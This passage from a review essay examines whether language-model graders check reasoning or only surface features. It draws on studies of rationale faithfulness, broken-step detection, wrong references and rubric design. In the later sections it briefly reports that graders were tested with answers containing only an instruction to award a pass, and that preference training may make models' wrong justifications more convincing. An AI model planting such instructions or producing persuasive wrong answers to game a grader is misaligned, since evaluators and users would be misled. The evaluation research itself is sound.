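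Tapwal and colleagues also measured whether the explanations reflected the label. An explanation scored 1 if it was closer in meaning to a description of the favoured label and 0 if it was closer to a description of the other label. The averages were about 0.43 for Mistral-7B, 0.25 to 0.35 for Llama-3.1-8B and at most 0.10 for the other three graders. Explanations unrelated to the labels might be expected to average about 0.5, so these values are not good evidence that the graders adapted their arguments to the labels.

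When a grader prefers a summary because of its label, its rationale is faithful if it cites the label, even though that is a bad reason, and unfaithful if it cites the summary's clarity instead. The test treats both cases as failures because it measures whether irrelevant information affects the grader. Tapwal and colleagues accept that passing the test is necessary for a reliable explanation but not sufficient.

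Their most useful result is that graders revised far fewer verdicts when they had to write down their evidence before scoring. In one version, the grader first wrote notes on each summary with supporting quotations, then had to score the summaries from those notes alone, without changing them. Revisions after the correct labels appeared fell to between 5% and 22%, and the graders declared a tie on 82% to 94% of the blind comparisons. Merely telling the graders to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency also made ties much more common, at about 71% to 84% of the blind comparisons, but the graders still revised 76% to 82% of their verdicts. The printed prompt for that version asks for the verdict before the explanation, so the graders may have chosen without first writing down how they assessed the criteria.

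These experiments used only small models and summaries, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. They make it plausible that evidence written down in advance stabilises a verdict, but can't show that it is the real cause of the verdict in the much larger graders of late 2026.

### Does the overall score follow from the grader's own scores?

Many graders score criteria such as correctness and style separately, then give an overall score. The separate scores are a short form of rationale, and it is easier to test whether they account for the overall score than to test whether written reasons do. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, using Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult chatbot requests. Four graders compared each answer with a baseline model's answer on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then overall.

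If the criterion scores f₁ to f₅ determine the overall score o, some set of weights should predict it:

o = b₀ + b₁f₁ + b₂f₂ + b₃f₃ + b₄f₄ + b₅f₅ + error.

Feuer and colleagues fitted this equation to each grader's scores, and also fitted a more flexible version that allowed for curves and interactions between criteria. They then calculated how much of the variation in the overall scores the better of the two left unexplained.

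| Grader | Variation left unexplained |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

When DeepSeek-R1-32B graded without reasoning, its scores on the five criteria barely predicted its overall verdict, so a user who read them as the reasons for that verdict would usually be misled. Reasoning before the verdict made the scores more predictive for both models the researchers tested this on, but they still left much of the verdict unexplained.

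Some of the unexplained variation may be legitimate. The prompt told the graders to consider how much each criterion mattered for the kind of request, so safety could count for more in a medical question than in a poem. A single set of weights can't capture that. But most of the criteria had rank correlations above 0.93 with each other. If they were that similar for individual answers, different weights would have changed the total very little. Failed outputs may also have added to the unexplained variation, because the researchers recorded "no preference" whenever they could not extract a verdict.

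Even a good fit would not prove that the criteria produced the verdict, because a grader could form an overall impression first and then choose criterion scores to match it, which is the halo effect. The test is therefore better at detecting unfaithful scores than at confirming faithful ones. The results also come from one benchmark and four graders, all of them old by the standards of 2026.

The mismatch between the criterion scores and the verdicts disappears from the published ranking. After Feuer and colleagues converted the verdicts into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players, the criteria explained at least 99.8% of the variation between models. They blame the conversion for hiding the uncertainty, although averaging over 500 requests would remove much of it anyway. A benchmark's ranking can therefore fit its criteria almost perfectly even when the scores for a single answer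 hardly explain its verdict, so a stable ranking doesn't help a student or doctor understand why a particular answer failed.

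## Which tests tell sound reasoning from the right vocabulary?

The most direct test is to change the reasoning in an answer, keep its conclusion and vocabulary, and see whether the grade changes. A second test is to reword a sound answer without changing its argument, which should leave the grade the same. Whoever edits the answer knows whether the grade should change, so neither test depends on the grader's explanation.

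Chen and colleagues edited single scientific claims in this way, and the method also works for whole arguments. It lets the tester control what is wrong with an answer, whereas removing clues from the medical case, as CLExEval did, only makes the question harder.

### One diagnosis in four versions

Suppose a 70-year-old man is tired and pale. His haemoglobin is low, his red blood cells are small, and he has little ferritin, a protein that stores iron. A test also finds hidden blood in his stool. The reference answer is iron-deficiency anaemia caused by bleeding in the gut.

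| Version | Answer | Grader that matches | Grader that checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Low ferritin shows that his iron stores are low. The blood in his stool suggests a slow bleed in the gut. Lost red cells take their iron with them, so the stores run down and he makes fewer, smaller red cells. Diagnosis: iron-deficiency anaemia from a bleeding gut. | Pass | Pass |
| One inference broken | The same, except: "Lost red cells leave their iron behind in the body, so the stores run down." | Pass | Fail |
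| Middle steps deleted | Low ferritin shows that his iron stores are low. Diagnosis: iron-deficiency anaemia from a bleeding gut. | Pass | Fail |
| Sound, in other words | His body has hardly any iron in reserve. The stool test points to a leak in the digestive tract, and blood carries iron out with it. He is anaemic because chronic blood loss has used up his iron. | May fail | Pass |

The broken version differs from the sound one by only a few words, but it has the iron staying in the body, in which case the stores wouldn't run down. Whether the shortened version should fail depends on the standard. A specialist could easily fill in the missing steps, but an exam that awards marks for explaining how the bleeding led to the anaemia should not award them to this version.

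No single version of the answer is enough to test a grader. A grader that fails every answer will catch the broken inference, and a grader that rewards length may fail the shortened answer only because it is short. Padding the shortened answer with sentences that repeat the case but add no reasoning controls for length.

### Graders caught most broken steps but also flagged many sound ones

In *C²-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) ran a large test of this kind on mathematical solutions. They started with PRM800K, a public collection of model-written solutions whose individual steps people had labelled, and kept 450 solutions in which every step was labelled correct and useful. These had a median of 13 steps. They then altered steps between 30% and 90% of the way through, so that graders couldn't succeed by reading only the beginning or the end.

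A language model broke a step by rewriting it so that it looked plausible but no longer followed from the previous steps. For example, "5! = 120" became "4! = 24", which is true but doesn't fit the argument, and "add 19x" became "subtract 19x". The rest of the solution stayed the same, including the final answer.

Mittal and Arike gave three graders from 2025 two tests. In the first, each grader was given the solution up to a certain step and judged whether that step followed. In the second, it was given the whole solution and had to name the first step that didn't follow, if there was one. The researchers repeated both tests on the original solutions to measure false alarms.

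| | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Single steps** | | | |
| Broken steps missed | 17.3% | 5.3% | 8.0% |
| Sound steps flagged | 11.4% | 29.6% | 10.4% |
| **Whole solutions** | | | |
| Broken solutions flagged | 89.3% | 88.4% | 94.2% |
| Broken step named exactly | 57.6% | 55.8% | 68.0% |
| Flawless solutions flagged | 54.9% | 49.3% | 40.4% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 missed the fewest broken steps but flagged almost three in ten sound ones. o4-mini missed slightly more but raised about a third as many false alarms, so it is the better grader for most purposes.

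On whole solutions, a flag from any of the three is only weak evidence of a broken step. If half of the solutions contained a broken step, only 62% of the solutions GPT-4.1 flagged would contain one, and 70% of those o4-mini flagged would.

The length of the solutions accounts for some of the false alarms. If a grader had an independent 5% chance of flagging each sound step, it would flag about half of all flawless 13-step solutions. The rates in the table correspond to 4% to 6% per step, lower than the graders' false alarm rates on single steps. A grader that marks long arguments therefore needs a very low error rate per step.

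The prompts may also have caused some of the false alarms, and a better prompt could well lower the rates. As printed in the paper, the prompts for both tests contain the steps of the solution but not the problem it solves. A step that uses a number from the problem could then seem unsupported, especially as the single-step prompt requires all necessary information to be present in the context. That prompt also requires the step to be a direct logical consequence of the earlier ones, while the human labels only required a step to be correct and useful. A step such as "Let x be the smaller number" may be useful without following from anything.

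When graders flagged a flawed solution, they named a step within two steps of the actual error in 76% to 81% of cases. On average, the step they named was 0.4 to 1.2 steps too early. Mittal and Arike suggest that graders stop at the first suspicious step. That fits the high rate of false alarms, because a grader that wrongly flags step 4 never reaches the real error in step 7.

o4-mini was better at catching faults in symbols than faults in words. It caught 93% to 95% of the steps in which little more than a number or an operator had changed, but only 81% of the 37 steps with a moderate amount of rewriting. The steps it missed also contained fewer mathematical symbols. This is a bad sign for medicine and law, where arguments consist almost entirely of words, although Mittal and Arike tested only mathematics.

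A few of the supposedly broken steps that the graders missed may have been valid, because a model wrote them and Mittal and Arike acknowledge that their quality varies. But all three graders caught the same 80% of these steps, so most were clearly broken. Mittal and Arike estimate that combining several graders could catch more than 98%. But if one objection were enough to fail a step, the combination would also flag at least the 29.6% of sound steps that DeepSeek-V3.1 flagged.

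### Graders gave incomplete solutions high scores

For the remaining test, Mittal and Arike deleted a random 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the steps in the middle region. The graders then scored how complete the reasoning was, from 0 (no steps present) to 4 (all present). A score of 3 means most of the relevant steps are present, and a score of 2 means several important ones are missing.

| Middle steps deleted | Reference score | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
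|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.47 | 3.82 | 3.90 | 3.75 |
| 30% | 3.06 | 3.74 | 3.86 | 3.63 |
| 50% | 2.44 | 3.39 | 3.67 | 3.26 |
| 70% | 2.17 | 2.95 | 3.29 | 2.91 |

The graders still gave an average score of about 3 after 70% of the middle steps were deleted. A typical 13-step solution has eight middle steps, so this deletion removes about six and leaves about seven. Crediting such a solution with "most of the relevant steps" is therefore generous but not absurd.

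The graders were also poor at identifying which solutions had lost the most important steps. At 70% deletion, the rank correlation between their scores and the reference scores was 0.33 for both GPT-4.1 and o4-mini and 0.15 for DeepSeek-V3.1. At 10% deletion, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave nearly every solution full marks, and its correlation was about zero.

GPT-4.1, one of the graders in the test, also produced the reference scores, with access to the original solution and a list of the deleted steps. Mittal and Arike argue that this didn't favour GPT-4.1 much, since o4-mini's scores were closer to the reference at every level. But both models come from OpenAI, and without human scores we don't know whether 2.17 is the right average for the most damaged solutions.

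One advantage of this arrangement is that GPT-4.1 used the same scale both times, so we can see that its score dropped from 2.95 to 2.17 when it was told what was missing. Being told about the deletions could have made it harsher, but it probably also missed many of the gaps on its own. Graders may overlook a gap because they can fill it in themselves, as a specialist would with the shortened anaemia answer.

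### Do graders fail sound answers in unexpected words?

Deng and colleagues tested the opposite kind of change on student answers in school science. They used a program to introduce changes such as typing errors, filler words, paraphrases and synonyms. The grader, Qwen2.5-72B, had the question, a reference answer and a rubric.

Replacing words with synonyms reduced the grader's agreement with the human labels more than any other change. Paraphrasing had almost no effect. That is surprising if the grader rewarded the expected vocabulary, since a paraphrase usually changes more of the wording than a few synonyms do.

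The grades probably fell because the program often chose bad synonyms. A program that replaces words without considering context could turn "his iron stores are low" into "his iron shops are low". Deng and colleagues looked at two answers that the grader wrongly failed after the swap, and found that the new words had changed the meaning or broken the grammar, so some of the lower grades may have been deserved. The experiment shows that the grader was sensitive to synonym replacement, but it is weak evidence that the grader would fail a sound answer worded well but unusually.

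### Giving the grader a wrong reference answer

Another test keeps the submitted answer the same and changes the reference answer. In the anaemia case, one could change the reference to "anaemia from vitamin B12 deficiency". A grader that compares conclusions would mark the sound answer wrong, but one that works through the case should flag the reference as wrong, because a lack of B12 typically makes red cells large, not small.

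In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave 13 graders short factual questions with wrong reference answers. Some of these references were random answers of the same type, such as "Bing Russell" for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. Others were plausible, such as "glaciers" instead of "volcanoes" for what Iceland is made of. For each question, the graders saw one correct answer and one that repeated the wrong reference.

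The table shows how often each type of answer passed on about 1,000 science questions. A grader that only followed the wrong reference would pass 0% of the right answers and 100% of those that repeated the reference. A grader that relied only on its own knowledge, and knew all the facts, would do the reverse.

| Grader | Right answer, random reference | Right answer, plausible reference | Repeats random reference | Repeats plausible reference |
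|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 6.3% | 14.0% | 60.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.8% | 11.7% | 32.1% | 76.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 57.9% | 36.5% | 30.3% | 94.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 76.9% | 59.2% | 47.1% | 97.3% |
| Qwen3-30B, with thinking | 25.4% | 5.8% | 94.4% | 97.2% |
| GPT-5 | 8.2% | 3.6% | 98.8% | 99.8% |

Qwen2.5-72B passed most of the correct answers even though they contradicted the reference, so it must often have used its own knowledge. This somewhat supports the idea that the model passes empty responses because it answers the question itself. But it could recall these facts at once, so the result doesn't show that it solves competition mathematics problems when it grades them.

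GPT-4o marked nearly every answer wrong when the reference was random, as if an answer had to agree with both the reference and the facts. Asking it to reason first widened the gap between its accuracy with correct references and with random ones, from 49 to 66 percentage points on the science questions. Lee and colleagues read 50 of the cases in which reasoning had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, and in all of them GPT-4o had relied on its own knowledge instead of the reference. Explicitly telling it to rely only on the reference reduced the gap to 34 points.

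GPT-5 followed the reference almost perfectly. Lee and colleagues count this as success because they define a correct answer as one that agrees with the reference. Following the reference is useful when it contains newer information than the model does. But a grader can follow the reference without evaluating the argument, so a good result on this test doesn't show that the grader checks reasoning.

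Newer graders also followed wrong reference solutions when marking physics. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, had five models mark GPT-3.5's answers to 1,151 school and textbook questions. Each model marked the answers without a solution, with the correct solution, and with a wrong one that had, for instance, the sign flipped or the main number doubled.

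The average error of the five models' combined mark was 12.7% of the available marks without a solution, 8.3% with the correct solution and 31.6% with the false one. The false solution caused the largest errors on the 652 answers that human markers had given full marks. Individual models gave these answers an average of only about 40% to 71% of the marks.

Even so, the order of the marks remained fairly close to the human order. For Claude Opus 4.5, the rank correlation fell from 0.89 with the correct solution to 0.72 with the false one. If the models had only matched answers to the false solution, they would have failed the right answers along with most of the wrong ones, leaving little correlation. They must have given some credit on other grounds, perhaps because they sometimes recognised that the answer was right. They gave only marks, so there are no explanations to check.

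References can also be wrong by accident. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) examined 40 reference answers to the mathematics and reasoning questions in MT-Bench and found that 15 were wrong or inconsistent. One gave the area of a triangle as 0 instead of 3 because of a sign error midway through an otherwise normal solution.

Krumdick and colleagues also edited correct references to make them wrong. On questions that GPT-4o could answer itself, agreement with human labels (kappa) was 0.69 with a correct human-written reference, 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with a wrong one. With a reference taken from a different question it was 0.50, close to the result with no reference. Graders evidently make little use of a reference that is clearly irrelevant but tend to follow one that is slightly wrong. In some cases, a grader identified the mistake in the reference and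 marked the answer correctly.

### Does the justification help a reader catch a wrong answer?

The tests so far measure the grader, but one can also measure whether a justification helps readers tell right answers from wrong ones. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) call this error verifiability. Readers, who can be people or language models, first judge an answer without its justification, and then the same or different readers judge it with the justification.

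This gives four groups of answers, because each answer is right or wrong and the judgment without the justification was correct or mistaken. Error verifiability is the average, over the four groups, of the share judged correctly with the justification:

error verifiability = (R₁ + R₀ + W₁ + W₀) / 4.

R stands for right answers and W for wrong ones. The subscript is 1 if the judgment made without the justification was correct and 0 if not. A reader who accepts every answer scores (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.5, however many of the answers are right.

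In a small human study, 19 students judged answers to 40 competition-style mathematics problems. They were correct 83.6% of the time without seeing a justification for the answer and 80.9% with one. Each figure rests on only 152 judgments, so the difference could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the justifications helped. With justifications, language models that answered without first reasoning improved from 55.0% to 84.8%. Justifications may mainly help readers who can't solve the problem themselves or haven't tried to.

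Three small commercial models served as the readers in the larger experiments. They caught a smaller share of a model's errors after it had been through preference training, in which it learns to produce answers that people prefer. For example, when Zhu and colleagues tested Tulu 3.1 8B on school arithmetic problems, the readers misjudged some of its wrong answers without the justification. With the justification, they caught 71.7% of these before preference training and 60.2% after it. The training may have made the wrong justifications more fluent and so more convincing.

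More accurate models also tended to have lower error verifiability. I would expect the method to produce some of this effect, since a strong model's mistakes are mostly on hard questions, where any reader would struggle to catch them. A strong model also makes few mistakes. If it gets 95% of 200 questions right, the ten it gets wrong determine half of its score.

Rewriting the justifications in simpler language, with numbered steps or in a more professional tone lowered error verifiability on school arithmetic by up to 0.08 and had small, mixed effects elsewhere. In mathematics, comparing a justification with other solutions to the same problem, then rewriting it to point out where they disagreed, raised error verifiability by 0.02 to 0.08. On factual questions, having a stronger model check each claim and mark the doubtful ones also helped, which is less surprising because readers could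 simply follow the marks.

Error verifiability suggests that a test set should include convincing mistakes by strong models, because a grader that catches a weak model's mistakes may miss a strong model's. But it concerns wrong answers, so it can't show whether a grader would notice the broken inference in the anaemia answer, where the diagnosis is right.

### How to run such a test

A reasonable test starts with about 100 cases like those the grader will mark in practice, each with an answer that an expert has confirmed is sound. Each answer then needs these versions:

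1. the original
2. the same argument in different words
3. the same words and conclusion with one inference broken
4. the same conclusion with the middle steps deleted
5. the shortened version, padded to its original length without adding any reasoning

The position of the broken inference should vary between answers, and most of the breaks should be in words rather than numbers. A language model can write the first drafts of these answers. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) describes software that produces paraphrases, rewrites that should reverse the verdict, and tests of length. These rewrites clearly violate the rubric, however, so they are probably easier to catch than one false inference in an otherwise good argument.

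An expert who doesn't know which version is which should then confirm that the reworded answers are still sound and the broken ones are not. The bad synonyms in Deng and colleagues' test show why this check is needed. The grader should mark each version in a separate call so that it can't compare them, using the same prompt and reference it will have in practice. Grading the original answers again with a plausible but wrong reference will show how much the verdict depends on the reference.

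An error rate of 10% measured on 100 cases has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, and using 400 cases would halve that margin. Even a grader that rejects all 100 broken answers in a test could still accept about 3% of broken answers in general. Extra versions of the same case add less information than new cases, because a grader that misunderstands the case will probably get several versions wrong.

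The results should include the false acceptance rate for each kind of unsound answer and the false rejection rate for the original and reworded answers. It also helps to report how often the grader both passed the original answer and failed the unsound version of it. A grader that passes everything or fails everything scores 0% on that measure, and random guessing scores 25%.

Leaving out either error rate can make the worse grader look better. Suppose a teacher has 100 single-step arguments, 90 sound and 10 broken, and the graders perform as they did on single steps in C²-Faith. DeepSeek-V3.1 would catch 9.5 of the broken arguments on average and o4-mini 9.2, so DeepSeek-V3.1 looks better on false acceptance alone. But it would also fail about 27 sound arguments, compared with 9 for o4-mini. Only about a quarter of the arguments it failed would actually be broken, compared with half for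 o4-mini.

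## Does a detailed rubric solve the problem?

A detailed rubric helps only if its criteria assess the reasoning. In the Polish exam, GPT-4o had a rubric and still gave high marks to judgments that the committee failed. The rubric listed topics with maximum scores but didn't specify which inferences a good judgment has to contain.

Rubrics are meant to replace one overall impression with several narrower questions, so that good style can't make up for a missing argument. A holistic rubric describes the whole answer at each score level, while an analytic rubric lists separate criteria and adds up their scores. An analytic rubric can therefore reserve points for the justification, but how well this works depends on how each criterion is worded.

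### Mentioning ferritin and using it

For the 70-year-old man with anaemia, low ferritin and blood in his stool, one common alternative to iron deficiency is anaemia of chronic disease, in which long-standing inflammation keeps the body from using its stored iron. That condition leaves ferritin normal or high, so a low value rules it out as the only cause. Here is how four answers fare when a grader applies each of two criteria exactly as written.

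| Answer | "Mentions ferritin" | "Uses the low ferritin to rule out anaemia of chronic disease" |
|---|---|---|
| Ferritin is low. Diagnosis: iron deficiency. | Met | Not met |
| Ferritin is low, as is usual in anaemia of chronic disease, but the blood in his stool suggests iron deficiency. | Met | Not met |
| Ferritin is low. In anaemia of chronic disease it would be normal or high, so this is iron deficiency. | Met | Met |
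| His iron stores are almost empty. If long-standing inflammation were the cause, they would be full. Diagnosis: iron deficiency. | Not met | Met |

The keyword criterion passes an answer with a false claim about ferritin and fails a sound answer that never uses the word. Adding more criteria of the same kind doesn't help. If the rubric also had the criterion "mentions chronic disease", the false answer would get as many points as the sound answer in the third row.

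The inference criterion separates the answers correctly only if the grader follows the argument. A grader that scanned for "ferritin" and "chronic disease" could still pass the false answer.

Some school rubrics build this distinction into their levels. *ALICE* (Sun, Gombert and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of 16,572 German student answers, mostly in science. For each scientific concept, the rubric distinguishes no use, use without content, non-targeted use and targeted use. A separate rubric covers skills such as reasoning. Expert markers agreed less about skills than about concepts in all three sciences, most clearly in chemistry (weighted kappa 0.65 against 0.86). Language models without special training generally did worse than trained scoring models, especially on concepts and skills.

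### An early experiment with science answers

Wu, Saraf and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Scoring Processes*, studied what a grader looks for without a detailed rubric. They had Mixtral, an open model from 2023, write its own marking rules for each of 12 written science questions for American middle-school students, and compared these with rules written by experts. Mixtral then graded 100 student answers per question under several conditions.

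| Marking rules given to Mixtral | Match with the experts' rules (F1) | Grading accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 34.8% |
| The experts' own | 1.00 | 50.4% |
| Mixtral's, after seeing expert rules for the other 11 questions | 0.66 | 49.4% |
| The same, plus a holistic rubric for the question | 0.75 | 54.6% |
| The same without the holistic rubric, plus up to five graded answers | 0.35 | 48.4% |

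Mixtral's grading accuracy is often quoted as rising from 33.5% without marking rules to just over 50% with the experts' rules. These figures come from the paper's text, which differs slightly from its results table. The answers were spread evenly over two or three grade levels, so random guessing would have been right at least a third of the time. Mixtral was hardly better than that without the rules, and still got almost half of the grades wrong with them.

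The evidence for shortcuts comes mainly from the rules Mixtral wrote after seeing graded answers. One rule required students to show the kinetic energy of water molecules before and after heating, but didn't require them to say that it rises. In a University of Georgia article, Xiaoming Zhai, one of the researchers, calls the underlying tendency "over-inferring". When a student mentions a rise in temperature, the grader treats the answer as showing that the student knows the particles move faster.

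Grading accuracy hardly revealed the problem, falling by only one percentage point even though the graded answers roughly halved the match between Mixtral's rules and the experts'. Wu and colleagues point out that students who use the right keywords probably also understand the topic. A keyword rubric can therefore work well on ordinary answers but fail once students learn which words earn marks.

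The 54.6% doesn't show that Mixtral wrote better rules than the experts. Accuracy varied by about 10 percentage points from question to question, so a four-point gap on 12 questions could easily be chance.

### What later studies found

Later graders do better with rubrics, although few studies isolate what the rubric contributes. In Deng and colleagues' test on school science answers, Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy fell from 76% with two categories to 57% with five, which included "partially correct", "contradictory" and "irrelevant". It often marked partially correct answers as correct and irrelevant ones as partially correct.

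The same grader rejected more than 90% of answers that contained only a phrase such as "Solution" or an instruction to award a pass. Qwen2.5-72B passed two thirds of the empty responses in the 2025 test described earlier. Categories for irrelevant answers may explain the difference, but the questions and the rest of the prompt also differed. In some of the remaining failures, the answer was only the word "solution", and the grader filled in the missing justification from the reference answer.

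Zhao and Li (2026), in *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring*, tested a five-dimension rubric on 996 answers from the same collection. The rubric scores whether an answer includes the right concepts separately from whether it relates them correctly, and it also scores completeness of reasoning, absence of contradictions and relevance. On a scale from 0 to 4, their GPT grader gave correct answers an average of 3.18 and answers that contradicted the reference an average of 1.48.

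With a pass mark of 3, that grader accepted about 10% of the incorrect answers and rejected 31% of the correct ones (calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall). It separated right from wrong answers better than word overlap with the reference did. But Zhao and Li did not test the same models without the rubric, so its five dimensions may have done little to improve the grading.

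Physics teachers use a similar scheme, scoring a student's claim, evidence and reasoning separately. In *Using an LLM to Investigate Students' Explanations on Conceptual Physics Questions* (2025), the share of students with a correct claim and a correct explanation differed by only 0 to 3% between a model and a human grader, though the two may not have passed the same students. The study also gives examples of students who made the right claim for the wrong reason and would probably have got a multiple-choice question right.

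*Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable result for model graders. The researchers had 15 open models grade 631 German answers in economics and medicine, in which students drew conclusions from sources they had found online. Replacing one human marker with the best combination of model and prompt maintained or improved agreement among the markers on 91 of 103 criteria. But the researchers tried 523 combinations, and the best of so many will look better than it is unless they confirm the result on new answers. They also cite a study by Emirtekin and Özarslan in which models agreed with human markers more on facts and definitions than on criteria that required inference.

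### Does more agreement between graders mean better grading?

When Song and colleagues had graders build their rubrics from expert knowledge, agreement fell overall but rose in two of the six subject areas. The correlation rose by 0.22 in education and 0.27 in academic writing (reported as 22% and 27%, though these are not percentage increases). In literature, it fell by 0.06.

Song and colleagues think that expert knowledge gives graders shared standards in fields that have them. The samples are too small to rule out chance, although Song and colleagues think the contrast with literature does so. Each subject had 12 to 19 tasks, and only two models' answers went through the full procedure. A correlation of 0.6 based on 15 answers has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.13 to 0.85.

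The results by language also look unstable. With the new rubrics, agreement about DeepSeek-R1's answers rose in English and fell in Chinese, while agreement about Qwen3-235B's answers fell in English and rose in Chinese. Song and colleagues suggest that knowledge works best in a model's main training language. That doesn't explain the difference, because the same three graders supplied the knowledge in every case, and DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B only wrote the answers.

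Even a reliable rise in agreement wouldn't show that the grades had become more accurate. Two graders who check only for the word "ferritin" will agree almost perfectly. Song and colleagues' study has no human grades for comparison, so it can't show whether the graders agree because they apply the same standard correctly or because they make the same mistake.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* does include human grades. Three language models from 2026 and a classifier called Jev, which returns probabilities without writing text, graded the same material by the same criteria. On all seven data sets with graded scales, they agreed more with each other than with the human labels. For essays by English learners, their average weighted kappa was 0.38 with each other and 0.18 with the human scores. Agreement among the human markers was 0.50, so unreliable human marking can't easily explain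 the gap. The models all tended to mark low, perhaps because the human markers followed conventions missing from the written criteria.

### Rubrics written by physicians

HealthBench, the collection of health conversations used in several studies above, is the best-known large set of expert criteria. Physicians wrote most of the criteria for a single conversation each, and another 34 "consensus" criteria apply to many. Its test set for graders contains 60,896 physician verdicts on 29,511 answers. *Does the Citation Matter?* used a sample of these and found a macro-F1 of 0.707 for GPT-4.1, almost the same as HealthBench's original result of 0.709.

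All the verdicts in that test set concern the 34 consensus criteria, but 85% of the criteria that GPT-4.1 then applied to Google's health summaries were written for a specific conversation. The 0.707 is therefore weak evidence of how well GPT-4.1 handled most of those criteria, and a criterion about one patient's symptoms may well be harder to apply than a general one.

Newer graders still often disagree with physicians on the consensus criteria. The three inexpensive language models in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* matched the majority of physicians on 70% to 80% of verdicts. They also made mistakes when checking whether an answer included a particular point. On chemistry answers, where most criteria require only that check, they matched the teaching assistants' labels 76% to 79% of the time.

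Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, wrote criteria that come closer to testing an argument. Their benchmark, Med Evidence Bench, includes 365 cases built from real Chinese laboratory reports, without a stated clinical question. Physicians divided the expected answer into stages and wrote separate criteria for each. These are the average scores of ten AI systems:

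| Stage | Average score |
|---|---|
| Identifies the relevant findings | 0.770 |
| Calculates a clinical index correctly | 0.392 |
| States the applicable rule and names a source | 0.165 |
| Applies the rule to this patient | 0.366 |
| Recommends suitable next steps | 0.160 |

A rubric that gave most of its points for mentioning abnormal results would have made all ten systems look competent. The same systems correctly answered at least 97% of multiple-choice questions about medical guidelines.

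Zhao, Yang and colleagues compared 1,296 verdicts from the grader, gpt-oss-120b, with the majority vote of three physicians. The grader's macro-F1 was 0.930, while individual physicians averaged 0.904 when compared with the other physicians. This doesn't mean that gpt-oss-120b is a much better grader than GPT-4.1 was on HealthBench, because the HealthBench figure compares the grader with every single physician's verdict, and no grader can match them all when physicians disagree.

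The grader scored lowest on the stage where a rule is applied to the patient, with a macro-F1 of 0.848. The physicians also scored lowest there, at 0.801, and their kappas ranged from only 0.48 to 0.69. Verdicts are therefore least certain on the criteria that test reasoning most directly. More detail doesn't always help. In DeLucia and colleagues' study, graders were poor at finding incomplete answers even with question-specific checklists.

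### Graders misapply clear criteria in two ways

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested 18 models on 2,458 yes-or-no criteria for long research reports and records of programming work by AI agents. The best grader for the reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a balanced accuracy of 94.7%, about the same as the human annotators' 94.5%. The criteria were unusually clear because the researchers had removed any that were ambiguous or combined several conditions.

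Most of the graders did worse on logic than on format. GPT-5.4 reached 95.1% on format and 86.4% on logic, but Gemini 3.1 Pro was equally good at both. Peng and colleagues examined the graders' incorrect verdicts and found two main kinds of error. Graders accepted partial evidence as if it met the whole criterion, or they added requirements that the criterion didn't contain. In the anaemia case, a grader making the first error would pass an answer that reports only the low ferritin. A grader making the second might fail the answer about empty iron stores because it doesn't use the phrase "chronic disease".

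Checking several criteria in one call saved money but could reduce accuracy. On the programming records, every model tested this way lost accuracy with four or five criteria per call, often by more than 10 percentage points. The effect on the reports was small. *RubricEval* (2026), which tests how well graders judge whether chatbot answers follow instructions, also found that checking one criterion at a time works better than checking a whole list, and that explicit reasoning helps. GPT-4o judged only 56% of *RubricEval*'s harder criteria correctly.

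### Adding points can hide a fatal error

Separate criteria create another problem when one part of an argument depends on another. Suppose an answer misreads the ferritin as high and then reasons correctly from that value to the wrong disease and the wrong treatment. The later steps may each earn points, even though none of them helps the patient. The same problem arises in grading mathematical proofs, where an early error can invalidate everything after it.

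Many grading prompts make this worse by deliberately limiting each verdict to a single criterion. A prompt in *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) includes the instruction "Do not penalize for weaknesses outside the scope of this criterion," and *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) uses a similar one. This sensibly guards against the halo effect, but the grading method then has to account for the dependence between steps separately from the individual verdicts.

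When a rubric averages its scores, an answer can pass even if it relates the concepts incorrectly. In Zhao and Li's scheme, an answer that scored 4 out of 4 on four dimensions and 0 on the fifth, relating the concepts correctly, would average 3.2, which is above the pass mark. In practice, such an answer would probably lose points for contradictions too.

Med Evidence Bench handles serious errors with a simple rule. Physicians list the errors that would make an answer dangerous or invalid, such as altering a test result or misusing an important threshold. An answer with any of these errors earns nothing for the whole case:

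score = points earned on cases without a listed error / points available on all cases.

A system that earns 8, 9 and 6 points on three 10-point cases would normally score 77%. If the 9-point answer contains a listed error, it gets zero and the overall score drops to 47%. The rule works only for errors that the physicians foresaw and the grader detects. It is also harsh, because a single false alarm by the grader reduces a good answer's score to zero.

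Adding up points also favors long answers, because they have more chances to meet a criterion. Zhao, Yang and colleagues asked two models for concise, normal and detailed interpretations of the same cases. Scores rose by about 0.058 on a 0-to-1 scale for every 1,000 extra characters. Some of that increase must reflect real content, since the detailed answers could include more reasoning.

### Sound answers that nobody foresaw

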